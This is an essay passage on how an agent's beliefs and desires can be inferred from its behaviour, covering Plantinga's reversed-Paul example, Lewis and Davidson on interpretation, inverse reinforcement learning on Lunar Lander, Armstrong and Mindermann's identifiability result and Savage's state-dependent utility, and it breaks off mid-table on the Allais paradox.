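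To keep him running, the observer has to extend the error to what he sees. Reversed Paul must treat each ordinary outcome x as an appearance, with the lottery's result as the reality behind it, and he must believe that nothing he ever experiences depends on that result. Let p_f(x | e) be ordinary Paul's probability for outcome x if he does f, after having had experience e. Reversed Paul assigns the same probability to the appearance of x, so he values f at

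Σ p_f(x | e) · [α · U(x) + β]

and his ranking still matches ordinary Paul's. The two men also expect every experience with the same probability, so no experience can favour one set of beliefs over the other.

Paul gets home, eats his supper and tells his family about the tiger, and he believes that this is what being dead is like. If the tiger mauls him, he feels the wounds but remains 90 per cent sure that he is unharmed, and no later examination changes that probability. He predicts his experiences perfectly but is wrong about what they are experiences of. The chess player needs a smaller illusion, that congratulations are really commiserations, and the Paul who worries about ghosts needs no illusion.

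*Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted* (Law, 2009) shows how easily a less careful pairing of beliefs and desires fails. Law imagines a creature that reasons counter-inductively, expecting the opposite of what it has observed. It sees that those who eat live and concludes that eating kills. Since it wants to die, it eats. But it also sees that those who hunt get food, and concludes that hunting prevents one from getting any. It wants food as a means of dying, so it stays at home and starves. The second error undoes the benefit of the first. To survive, the creature must be wrong about what eating does but right about how to get food. Relabelling likewise puts the error only in the last step of the chain from action to outcome.

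The error must also stay the same over time. Law considers a creature that sees a rabbit whenever a tiger is there. It can survive if it wants to run away from rabbits. If it sees a rabbit one day, a chair the next and a side of beef the day after, no set of desires will save it. Reversed Paul's lottery avoids this problem because he has the same 90 per cent and 10 per cent belief every time a tiger mauls him. A bad memory causes similar trouble. A creature that first believes that food keeps it alive and later believes that food kills will eat at only one of those times, whether it wants to live or to die.

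A false story that fits only one difficult task is also not enough. In another of Law's examples, a team has to get past a snake on a narrow ledge to reach some food. One member might instead believe that a little man will hand him a tickling stick if he walks along a white line, jumps after 15 seconds and reaches down. If he wants to be tickled, and thinks that eating the stick will make someone tickle him, he gets the food. But if the next meal is across a chasm that the team can only cross by laying down a tree trunk, he will go over the edge if he acts on the same belief. Reversed Paul avoids this because he has accurate beliefs about ledges, snakes and chasms, and is wrong only about what he gets at the end.

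Law is arguing against Plantinga's claim about evolution, and he doesn't deny that an observer could build a suitable set of beliefs by hand. But one of his arguments counts against using those beliefs as an explanation. He argues that a creature that systematically mistakes the positions of objects, yet still behaves well, would probably have evolved by first getting the positions right and then scrambling them, and that the scrambling would bring it no benefit. Similarly, before Reversed Paul can know which lottery to believe in, he must recognise a mauling as a mauling and give it the number 0.1, which is ordinary Paul's utility for it divided by 10. The observer has therefore kept the old utility function and relabelled it as a belief.

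### Lewis and the charitable interpreter

A description may fit everything an agent does and still be wrong. In philosophy, *radical interpretation* is the task of working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one of its two founders, David Lewis, begins with all the physical facts about a person, while the other, Donald Davidson, in effect begins with behaviour. Both thought the interpreter needs further principles to choose between the descriptions that fit.

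In 1974 Lewis proposed several principles for interpreting Karl. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, the principle of charity, requires the interpreter to credit Karl, as far as possible, with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led. Reversed Paul satisfies the first principle, because his beliefs and desires give him good reasons to run. He fails the principle of charity, because nothing in his life has given him evidence that death is like supper with his family. The interpreter ought still to credit Paul with false beliefs about tigers if, for example, someone had spent years deceiving him about them.

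One objection is that people constantly fall short of what they ought to believe. Jago directs it mainly at Daniel Dennett in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*. Dennett recommends predicting behaviour by asking what a rational agent in the same position would believe and want. Jago notes that such methods have trouble explaining false beliefs, and argues that they also attribute too many true ones. For example, they predict that any student who wants to give correct answers will do very well in a first logic exam. Dennett proposes starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards as needed. Jago finds no satisfactory measure of how far to revise, since a mathematician may handle hard proofs in one field and miss easy consequences in another. Without such a measure, an interpreter has no clear point at which to stop before reaching reversed Paul. People do sometimes hold beliefs nearly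 as strange as his. Some patients with Cotard's syndrome, a rare psychiatric condition, insist that they are dead.

Charity applies to desires as well as beliefs, and the two can conflict. When an agent's behaviour looks wrong to the interpreter, charity about its beliefs favours attributing odd desires to it, while charity about its desires favours attributing mistakes. An interpreter who is sure that everyone ought to want the same thing will attribute mistakes, which is the imperialism that Armstrong's reader had in mind. Lewis's principle doesn't specify how to trade one kind of charity against the other.

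Lewis later argued, in 1983, that many different sets of beliefs and desires fit the same behaviour, and that interpreters should favour contents built from natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. For instance, they should credit Karl with a basic desire for a long life rather than a desire for a long life if he wasn't born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if he was.

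This principle counts against the lottery that Paul mistakes for a mauling, since its nine-to-one odds come only from another man's utilities. It counts much less against a plain swap, because "death" and "escape" are equally natural whichever of them Paul wants, and the backwards chess player thinks only about winning and losing. Charity is still needed to rule out these swaps. Many philosophers also doubt that some properties are natural independently of human interests, and those who do will find a preference for natural properties hard to justify.

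### Davidson on massive error

Davidson had his own principle of charity, which was to interpret others "in a way that optimizes agreement" (quoted in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, 2019). His reason was that we identify what a belief is about partly by the other beliefs that surround it. He asked whether ancient people who knew nothing of the sun and planets really believed that our earth was flat. Someone who is wrong about almost everything about a subject may have no beliefs about it at all. Davidson also held that, in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it.

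That second claim seriously weakens the case for reversed Paul. The state that the observer calls "Paul's belief that he is dead" arises exactly when Paul is safe at home, so on Davidson's view it is a belief that he is safe. The matching desire must then be a desire for safety, which means the observer was describing ordinary Paul with two words swapped.

But Davidson's argument is about massive error, and some re-descriptions require very little error. The chess player has the rules backwards but knows a great deal about chess, so his belief about checkmate is clearly about checkmate. The Paul who serves his ancestors agrees with us about tigers, trees and his own body. A critic may also doubt that massive error is impossible. If scientists removed a woman's brain last night and now feed it signals from a computer, it seems that she still has beliefs about her kitchen this morning, and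 that they are false. Agreement with an interpreter also doesn't guarantee truth if the interpreter is wrong too. Davidson replied that even an interpreter who knew everything would have to find most of her beliefs true to understand her, but this assumes that such an interpreter could understand her.

### What evolution could have built

Philosophers who use biology to reply to Plantinga treat Paul as a possible creature and ask how likely he is. According to *Naturalism Defeated*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a volume of essays on Plantinga's argument, Jerry Fodor describes a plausible history in which natural selection favoured our minds because they produced mostly true beliefs that helped us survive. Plantinga answers that nobody has explained how the content of a belief could help cause behaviour. If he is right, that doesn't help the observer, because wanting to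 pet a tiger would then explain Paul's running no better than wanting to live.

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that Plantinga considers every creature he can conceive of, whereas selection acts only on variants that occur. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun, not because machine guns would have worked less well. Similarly, a belief in witch-trees might serve as well as a belief in trees, but Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think that our ancestors included people with such beliefs.

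They also argue that "true beliefs are no likelier to evolve than false ones" doesn't follow from "selection acts only on behaviour". Once we know that a storm is coming, a low barometer reading gives no further evidence about whether it will rain, but barometers can still be useful to people who don't know about the storm. Similarly, once a creature's behaviour is fixed, the truth of its beliefs may make no further difference to its survival, but true beliefs may still be much more likely to produce the behaviour that helps it survive. Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, add an objection closer to Davidson's, that Plantinga's idea of how beliefs get their content is incoherent.

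Plantinga can reply that religion is nearly universal and that naturalists think it both false and adaptive. By their own account, then, our ancestors had a large system of useful false beliefs. This supports the example in which Paul serves his ancestors' ghosts far better than it supports the one in which he thinks he is dead.

The biological replies also establish less than Lewis's and Davidson's principles. They make reversed Paul improbable, given how people came to exist, but not impossible. Lewis and Davidson would say that the description is false of Paul even if he had come into being by accident yesterday, although Lewis would have little basis for applying charity to a man with no past.

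## Players who crash a simulated lander: strange goals or wrong beliefs?

Plantinga could decide what Paul wanted and then choose beliefs to fit, but an observer who sees only what someone does has to infer both. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), an early attempt at this problem, used the video game Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Beginners often crash. Methods for inferring goals from behaviour, known as *inverse reinforcement learning*, usually assume that the player knows what the controls do and makes only random mistakes. On that assumption, someone who keeps crashing in the same way seems to have odd goals. Reddy and colleagues assumed instead that the players wanted to land but had wrong beliefs about the game's physics.

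A simplified game shows why the observer needs some such assumption. A player nearing the ground can fire the engine, which burns fuel but always lands her safely, or coast, which lands her safely only a quarter of the time. Suppose a safe landing is worth 4 to her, a crash is worth 0 and burning fuel subtracts 1. Firing is then worth 3 and coasting 1. To allow for slips, the observer assumes that she picks each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. The observer therefore expects her to fire e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as she coasts, and so to coast about 12 per cent of the time.

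In fact she coasts half the time, so the two actions must look equally good to her. She may think that coasting is safe three-quarters of the time, which would make it worth 3. Or she may know the true odds and hate burning fuel so much that she counts it as a loss of 3, which would lower the value of firing to 1.

### Learning beliefs from known goals

Reddy and colleagues first fixed the players' goals by telling them the rules and assuming that each player's reward was the game's own scoring. The scoring gives a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds, and smaller penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the site. The flags could be in any of nine places, which made nine tasks with known rewards.

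The method then looks for the physics that would make a player's actions sensible. For any candidate physics T, it computes the value of taking action a in situation s:

Q(s, a) = the average, over the next situations s′ that T predicts, of R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)

R is the reward for that step, and γ is a discount on later rewards. V(s′) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′, which measures how good the player's options will be from s′ onwards. As in the simplified game, the player takes each action with a probability proportional to exp Q. The method looks for the T that makes the recorded actions most probable. In practice it fits Q and T together and penalises any Q that doesn't satisfy the equation.

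With only one landing site, the method may infer a T in which every action leads straight to the site. Having several sites makes this harder, because the method assumes the player has the same beliefs about the physics at every site. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T so that each button has an effect that some button really has, as if the player had mixed up the buttons.

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated players whose false beliefs they had chosen themselves. One player moved around a grid of 49 squares with wrong beliefs about what the buttons did, and the method became more accurate with data from more tasks. Another steered a sliding object as though it had no inertia and the keys set its speed directly. The method recovered both players' false beliefs. A standard method for inferring goals failed when it assumed that the player on the grid knew what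 the buttons did, but succeeded when it used the beliefs the new method had learned. A rival method that estimated goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the right beliefs too hard to find.

### Twelve players and a slower game

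Twelve people then practised for 9 to 18 rounds and played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, some starting with help and others without it. The computer evaluated 100 random settings of the game's physics, each a list of seven numbers such as engine power and game speed. The players' actions made most sense in a game that was slower and had weaker gravity than the real one.

The help used this fitted physics. For each button a player pressed, the computer worked out where she seemed to expect the craft to go, and then took the action that would bring it closest to that result in the real game. It never used her reward to do this. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help than without it (p < 0.0001 for both). They also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

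| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |

The last row shows that players enjoyed the game more when they crashed less, which is some evidence against strange goals such as wanting to crash. The evidence for false beliefs is weaker. With help, the craft moved 30 per cent more slowly, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. Someone who knew exactly how the lander falls but couldn't react in time would also crash, and would also do better with a slower craft. Reddy and colleagues allow that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to compute. They could compare the fitted beliefs with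 the true ones for the simulated players, but not for the twelve human players, whose actual beliefs are unknown.

### Any goal fits a faulty enough planner

The observer's task gets much harder if a player may also be bad at pursuing her goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner includes her skill, biases and mistakes. Her *policy*, meaning her behaviour in every situation, is p(R).

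Every reward function fits every policy, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. This holds even when the observer already knows everything the person would do in the given environment, so watching her for longer won't help identify her reward function.

One might hope to exclude such planners by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that several absurd explanations are among the simplest. For the player who crashes, these include:

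- She wants nothing, and her planner presses these buttons regardless.
- She wants to press exactly the buttons she presses, and her planner takes whatever pays best at once.
- She wants to avoid pressing those buttons, and her planner takes whatever pays worst at once.

Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy, so a program for any planner-reward pair that fits can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each absurd pair needs only that program and a line or two more. The observer also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If the player wants to land, the observer can negate both her reward function and her planner. The new description, in which she wants to crash and is systematically bad at it, is barely longer.

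Limiting the length of the reward function alone, or of the planner alone, doesn't exclude these pairs, because one half of each pair is trivial. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. The result does depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could make any favoured explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it would have to include many details about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are wrong, simplicity might favour a reasonable explanation over the absurd ones, but it still wouldn't separate that explanation from its opposite.

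A machine that tries to serve someone's goals after watching her runs a large practical risk. Whatever it does, it falls short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall under some reward function that her behaviour can't rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which it can't get from observation alone. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

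### How a false belief differs from bad planning

A rational agent with false beliefs is a special case of this framework. Her planner takes a reward function and returns the best policy for it given her beliefs. This limits her behaviour in ways that an arbitrary planner would not.

Suppose the observer of the simplified game knows that using fuel lowers the player's utility by 1 and that the player knows firing is safe. The player will then coast about 5 per cent of the time if she thinks coasting always ends in a crash, and 73 per cent of the time if she thinks it is always safe. If she coasts 90 per cent of the time, no belief about coasting can explain it, and the observer has to question the assumptions made about her goals or her planning.

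Information should also affect the two faults differently. Someone who overrates coasting should change her behaviour once convinced of the true odds, but the player with the minus signs already knows them. She wants to crash, knows that coasting is more likely to achieve that, and still tends to fire. Relabelling could also turn someone who wants to land into someone who wants to crash, but only by making her wrong about which outcome is which, whereas the faulty planner needs no false belief.

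In practice, an observer may see too little behaviour to tell strange goals from wrong beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds the last two tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. These goals are opposites in this hand, but calling is rational under either explanation, so one call can't show which is right. It would help to see what she does in a hand where she knows Bob's cards.

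Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how Alice reaches her decision. If she considers only the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants money. But to tell this from her brain, an observer must know which part of the calculation represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, and those parts aren't labelled.

### Fixing one half to find the other

Even if the player is as rational as the simplified game assumes, the observer has too many unknowns to infer her goals and beliefs from her choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and computer scientists deal with this problem. In a game with ten situations and three actions, the player's choices give the observer 20 independent frequencies, but her beliefs about what each action does contain 270 unknown probabilities, and her rewards add more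 unknowns.

Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the probability that a player takes each action is a reward function that always fits her behaviour perfectly. For the player who coasts half the time, both actions have a reward of log 0.5, or about −0.69. Every situation then has a value of zero, so her beliefs about what her actions lead to make no difference. A comment under *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* makes the more general point that every policy fits every set of beliefs if the values are convoluted enough.

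The observer can narrow down the explanation by assuming something about either the player's goals or the player's beliefs. In each row of this table, a safe landing is worth 4 and a crash is worth 0.

| What the observer knows | What coasting half the time reveals |
|---|---|
| Fuel costs her 1 | She thinks coasting is safe 75 per cent of the time |
| She knows coasting is safe 25 per cent of the time | Fuel costs her 3 |
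| In weaker gravity, where she knows coasting is always safe, she coasts 73 per cent of the time | Fuel costs her 1, and in normal gravity she thinks coasting is safe 75 per cent of the time |
| In the same weaker gravity, she coasts 95 per cent of the time | Fuel costs her 3, and in normal gravity she thinks coasting is safe 25 per cent of the time |

Reddy and colleagues took the approach in the first row, which suits games and sports. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how servers thought serve direction affected their chances.

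Economists more often know, or assume, the beliefs. Under *rational expectations*, people's beliefs match the actual frequencies, which a researcher can estimate from data. Like the assumption that the founder was calibrated, this excludes false beliefs from the start, and it still leaves the rewards partly open. Take any function h that gives each situation a number, and let p(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in situation s leads to s′. If β is the discount on later rewards, then the reward function

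r(s, a) + β · Σ h(s′) · p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

leads to exactly the same choices as r. The player expects to receive h(s′) on reaching a situation and gives it back on leaving, so over a whole game everything cancels except the amount for the starting situation, which she can't change. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data from one environment removes this freedom if rewards can depend on both the situation and the action. Researchers often remove it by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

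A second environment helps because the amounts no longer cancel when the probabilities change. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to determine the rewards, apart from a constant. The agent must act optimally on the correct dynamics in both. The last two rows of the table need a little less, since the player has to be right only about weaker gravity. But she must also have the same goals in both places, and without some limit on how her planning may change, a second environment doesn't get round Armstrong and Mindermann's result. (An agent with influence over the states can supply similar evidence, as the archer did.)

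Mistakes about a player's beliefs also lead to mistakes about her goals. Suppose she thinks coasting is safe 75 per cent of the time, and at a new site she fires 73 per cent of the time, with the fuel penalty still at 1. Firing must be better than coasting by 1 after the fuel penalty, and so by 2 before it. She thinks firing raises her chance of landing by 25 percentage points, so the landing is worth 8 to her. An observer who assumes she knows the true figure, 25 per cent, concludes that it is worth only 2.67. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model leaves out something that matters to the choice, the reward it learns can include the effects of the traveller's beliefs. For example, drivers who avoid a road because they wrongly expect it to be jammed may seem to dislike the road itself.

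An observer might infer goals and beliefs together by Bayes's rule, giving each combination a starting probability and then raising the probability of those that better predict what the player does. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets out such a calculation but simplifies it by assuming that the agent knows its environment perfectly. Without that assumption, the starting probabilities can decide the answer. Suppose the observer initially considers a false belief about coasting nine times as likely as an extreme dislike of burning fuel. The odds will still be nine to one after a thousand rounds, because under both explanations the player coasts half the time.

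Some economists ask people directly what they believe. Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should have people state their expectations as probabilities, instead of assuming that those expectations are rational. If the player says that coasting is safe 75 per cent of the time, the observer can work out that using fuel lowers her utility by 1. This only works if people are honest and know what they believe, and they may not know what they believe about the physics of a fast game. Without help, the lander's players on average leaned towards agreeing that they understood the physics, but they played as though gravity were weaker than it was.

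### Predicting an agent without knowing its beliefs

An observer who can't settle what an agent believes may still be able to narrow down what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far this is possible for AI systems. It assumes that the AI acts as if it had a model of causes and effects and chose whatever maximises expected utility in that model. It also assumes that the observer's data record the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about what each decision leads to in its training environment are correct. Its beliefs about other environments may still be wrong.

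One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the training data, 40 per cent of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half. Doctors want to use the AI for people who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond to the treatments at that level, so the AI may believe anything about their response.

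| | Lowest success rate the AI could expect | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The AI can therefore rate treatment 1 anywhere from 0.4 below treatment 0 to 0.8 above it, so the observer can't predict which it will choose. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree with all the training data. In one, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 0 scores 0.2, while in the other, treatment 1 scores 0.4 and treatment 0 scores 0.8.

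The range narrows when the new condition was common in training. If 90 per cent of patients had already had that level of blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would work for at least 90 per cent of everyone and treatment 0 for at most 45 + 10 = 55 per cent. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1, as with these success rates they could whenever the share is above two-thirds. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever this kind of test fails to rule out a decision, there is a model that fits the data and on which the AI would take that decision. Data from several environments in which the AI is grounded narrow the range further.

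Other results are less encouraging. If the AI learns that something about the environment has changed but not how, its past behaviour rules nothing out. Behaviour also can't show whether the AI thinks its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. But it can narrow the AI's beliefs about whether its decisions harm people to a range.

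Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, treatment 1's lead could be as low as −0.55 instead of −0.4. The limit falls further if the AI has come to value something other than the utility in the data. For example, if the AI counts a recorded success as a success with a probability of at least 0.9, the lower limit on treatment 1's lead is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's own utility relates to the recorded one, the 0.9 becomes 0 and the limit falls to −1, the lowest value possible, as it would under unrestricted relabelling.

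## When do two agents have the same preferences?

In *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, the billionaires April and Autumn both start out thinking that research on AI alignment has a 0.001 per cent chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. They therefore value the research at 100,000 lives and give to a malaria charity instead, because it does more good. Then April raises the chance of success to 10 per cent, while moral arguments about future people lead Autumn to raise the value of success to 100 trillion lives. Both now value the research at 1 billion lives and fund it. Whether they have the same preferences depends on what else they would choose, and on what a preference is.

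### Telling the donors apart

Suppose April and Autumn can also pay for a scheme to deflect asteroids, which has a known 0.1 per cent chance of saving humanity. Both think that saving humanity this way would be as good as solving alignment, so if each can afford to fund only the scheme or the research, they should pick whichever they think is more likely to work. April picks the research and Autumn picks the scheme.

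That choice shows that their beliefs differ, as a side bet would. We can show that their values differ by keeping the chance fixed and changing the prize. If the alternative to the scheme is a vaccine that is certain to save 50 million lives, April buys the vaccine, because a 0.1 per cent chance of saving 10 billion lives is worth only 10 million lives to her. Autumn pays for the scheme, because the same chance is worth 100 billion lives to her.

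Good news about the research would also make their preferences differ. Suppose they both see a result that is ten times as probable if the research will work as if it won't. April's probability rises from 10 to 53 per cent, and she now values the research at 5.3 billion lives. Autumn's probability rises almost tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, and she values it at 10 billion. If a rival project were certain to save 7 billion lives, both would have preferred it before the result, but only April would prefer it afterwards. Equally strong bad news would leave their valuations close, at 110 million lives for April and 100 million for Autumn.

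A third donor, June, is much harder to tell from April. She agrees with Autumn that the research has a 0.001 per cent chance of working and that success would be worth 100 trillion lives. But June also gives everything else 10,000 times as much weight if the research would work, and 0.9 times as much if it wouldn't. This applies to a child whom a mosquito net saves and to a dollar that June wins in a bet. (Whether the research would work if someone paid for it is a fact that none of the donors can change.)

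A full reweighting turns April into June, because 10 per cent is 10,000 times 0.001 per cent. June therefore makes the same choices as April, before and after any evidence. After the good news, June values the research at 10 billion lives, as Autumn does, but the rival project's 7 billion lives now count as 13.3 billion for her, so she chooses the rival.

### Three accounts of preference

Many economists treat a preference as a ranking of acts. On this account, April and June have the same preferences, while April and Autumn don't, even though they make the same grant. Baccelli explains that in the "revealed preference" framework, which prevails in economics, any statement about preference must translate into one about choice. This requirement ties the theory to what can be observed. Grant and Karni accept that only the product of probability and utility matters for predicting what one person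 will do alone, so treating preferences as rankings of acts loses nothing when that is the only aim.

But if preferences are rankings of acts, April's preferences changed when she learned more about the research. She would probably say that she wanted the same thing all along and had found a better way to get it. Similarly, two doctors who both want a patient to recover but disagree about a drug would have different preferences.

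A ranking of acts can also mislead someone who has to deal with the agent. Grant and Karni's envious advertising agent can run a narrow campaign for his client's concert or a wide one, which rules out low demand but takes him more effort. The client mistakes his envy for pessimism and calculates that a fee of $16, payable unless demand is low, is just enough to make him run the wide campaign. She expects this to leave her with $134 on average. But with that fee, the narrow campaign is worth 2.33 to him and the wide one 2, so he runs the narrow one. She ends up with about $99 on average, when she could have had $109 by asking for the narrow campaign and paying him $1.

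The agent ranks campaigns differently from the man the client had in mind, so the two don't rank all acts alike. An economist could reply that the client has looked at too few acts, but she has to write the contract before she sees the agent choose a campaign.

Another account treats preferences as a ranking of outcomes. On this account, April's preferences stayed the same when she changed her mind about the research, and Autumn's changed when the moral arguments persuaded her. They now have different preferences, because April would rather save 11 billion lives by some other means than solve alignment, and Autumn wouldn't. This account fits the way people talk about wanting the same thing and disagreeing about how to get it.

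On this account, whether April and June have the same preferences depends on what we count as an outcome. If "a net saves a child" is a single outcome, they rank all outcomes alike. If "a net saves a child, and the research would work" is a different outcome from "a net saves a child, and the research wouldn't work", they disagree. June would rather have one child saved in the first case than 10,000 in the second. No grant lets her choose between these, because she can't control whether the research would work.

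A preference might instead be a state of mind that, together with the agent's beliefs, explains both rankings. April and June then have different preferences that happen to produce the same choices. An advantage of this view is that April's new opinion of the research could explain why she started to fund it. The forum post *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* explains that on the standard approach, the agent's preferences come first, and an agent doesn't prefer an act because the act has a higher expected utility. April's new opinion would then not explain her choice. The drawback of the state-of-mind view is that preferences can differ in ways that no choice would ever show.

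| If preferences are | April and Autumn have | April and June have |
|---|---|---|
| a ranking of acts | different preferences, despite the same grant | the same preferences |
| a ranking of outcomes | different preferences | the same or different ones, depending on how we describe outcomes |
| a state of mind behind both | different preferences | different preferences |

### Savage's advice about prizes

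Savage's advice for a prize that isn't worth the same in every state was to describe it more fully until it is. Ideally, as the economist Franz Dietrich puts it, outcomes capture everything that ultimately matters.

Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), published as an appendix to an essay by Drèze, challenged this with the man who bets on his wife's survival because money would mean little to him without her. Baccelli calls him Mr Smith and works out several ways he might react to her death. In one, Mr Smith would renounce the world and find money a burden, so x dollars would have a utility of x if she lived and −x if she died. He gives her a 2/3 chance of surviving the operation. A dollar for certain is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to him, so he would want one. A dollar that he gets only if she dies is worth −1/3, which is less than a ticket that never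 pays. Under Savage's method, this preference would imply that he believes her death is less likely than an impossible event.

The puzzle disappears if we distinguish "a dollar and she is alive" from "a dollar and she is dead". But Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane object that some redescribed prizes can't occur in some states. As with the swimsuit, the new descriptions create acts that nobody could perform. With prizes of $0 and $1 and two results of the operation, Mr Smith originally has four acts to rank. The fuller descriptions give four outcomes, which Savage's theory combines into 16 acts. Only four of those acts pair each state with an outcome that fits it. One of the other 12 gives "a dollar and she is alive" even if the operation kills her.

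Savage answered Aumann by imagining that the wife could die and still return in good health. He doesn't seem to have thought the problem called for a new theory. In June 1971, five months after the date of Aumann's letter, he signed a new preface for *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972). In it he wrote that the half of the book on personal probability and utility would not need radical revision, and that he would only add some less formal arguments for the same conclusion.

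Baccelli has another objection to redescribing prizes. An agent's preferences can violate Savage's postulates P3 and P4. If we include the state in the description of every prize, no agent's preferences violate them, and the theory can no longer describe people whose utility depends on the state, although insurance economists often describe such people.

Other theorists have tried to avoid impossible acts. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, propose solving the problem of constant acts with utilities that vary with the context. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) gives each state its own list of possible outcomes, which makes sense when one state involves someone's death. An outcome must have the same value across states only if it appears on more than one list. To find the agent's probabilities, the method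 needs decision trees with hypothetical probabilities for the states, and even hypothetical choices of those probabilities.

Describing outcomes more fully or using separate lists won't settle whether a donor is April or June. If every outcome's description includes whether the research would work, no outcome can occur in both states. The requirement that an outcome be worth the same in every state where it occurs then rules nothing out, so the observer can still change the probabilities and adjust the utilities to compensate.

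### Which differences count

An observer who may split outcomes at will can make almost any behaviour look consistent, so philosophers have sought rules for when to split them. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss a rule that Broome proposed in 1990. Under this rule, two outcomes count as different exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

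In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but a guest offered only the small and middle-sized slices takes the small one. If both guests have the same tastes, no ranking of the slices by size explains both choices. But they may think it rude to take the largest slice on the plate. The middle-sized slice is the largest on only one of the plates. Good manners are a reason to care about that difference, so Broome's rule allows us to treat taking the slice from one plate and taking it from the other as different outcomes.

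Under Broome's rule, we have to ask whether it could be rational for June to care more about a child in a world where alignment research would work. It might be, since such a child may have a better chance of growing old, which could justify some extra weight. But it is hard to see how this could justify a factor of 10,000, or why a dollar won in a bet should get the same factor. Someone who follows the rule would therefore not accept most of June's distinction as a real one, and would conclude either that June is irrational or that she is really April.

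Baccelli and Mongin find that "rational" is ambiguous. It may mean only that the agent's choices fit together, given what she wants, or it may mean that what she wants is justifiable. In the second sense, we have to ask whether politeness was appropriate at that table. June's choices fit together exactly as well as April's, so she is rational in the first sense, and only the second counts against her.

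The philosopher James Dreier objects instead that a guest might take the small slice because she is confused, so the fact that manners would have justified her choice doesn't show that they explain it. Lara Buchak draws from his work the rule that we should distinguish outcomes only when the agent actually prefers one to the other. She draws from Philip Pettit's work the rule that outcomes differ when they differ in some property that the agent wants or dislikes. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that the second rule is separate from the first, because those properties are the agent's reasons for her preferences. They favour the rule about actual preferences, and would substitute Broome's when it is impractical to find out what the agent thinks.

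We could ask Sen's guests about their preferences. Under the rule about actual preferences, we would distinguish June's two outcomes if she cared more about one than the other. But we can't determine from her choices whether she does, which is the problem we started with.

### Saving an axiom by renaming a prize

Splitting outcomes can also protect expected utility theory from evidence against it. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to consider four gambles on a ball drawn from an urn of 100, with prizes in millions of francs:

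| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
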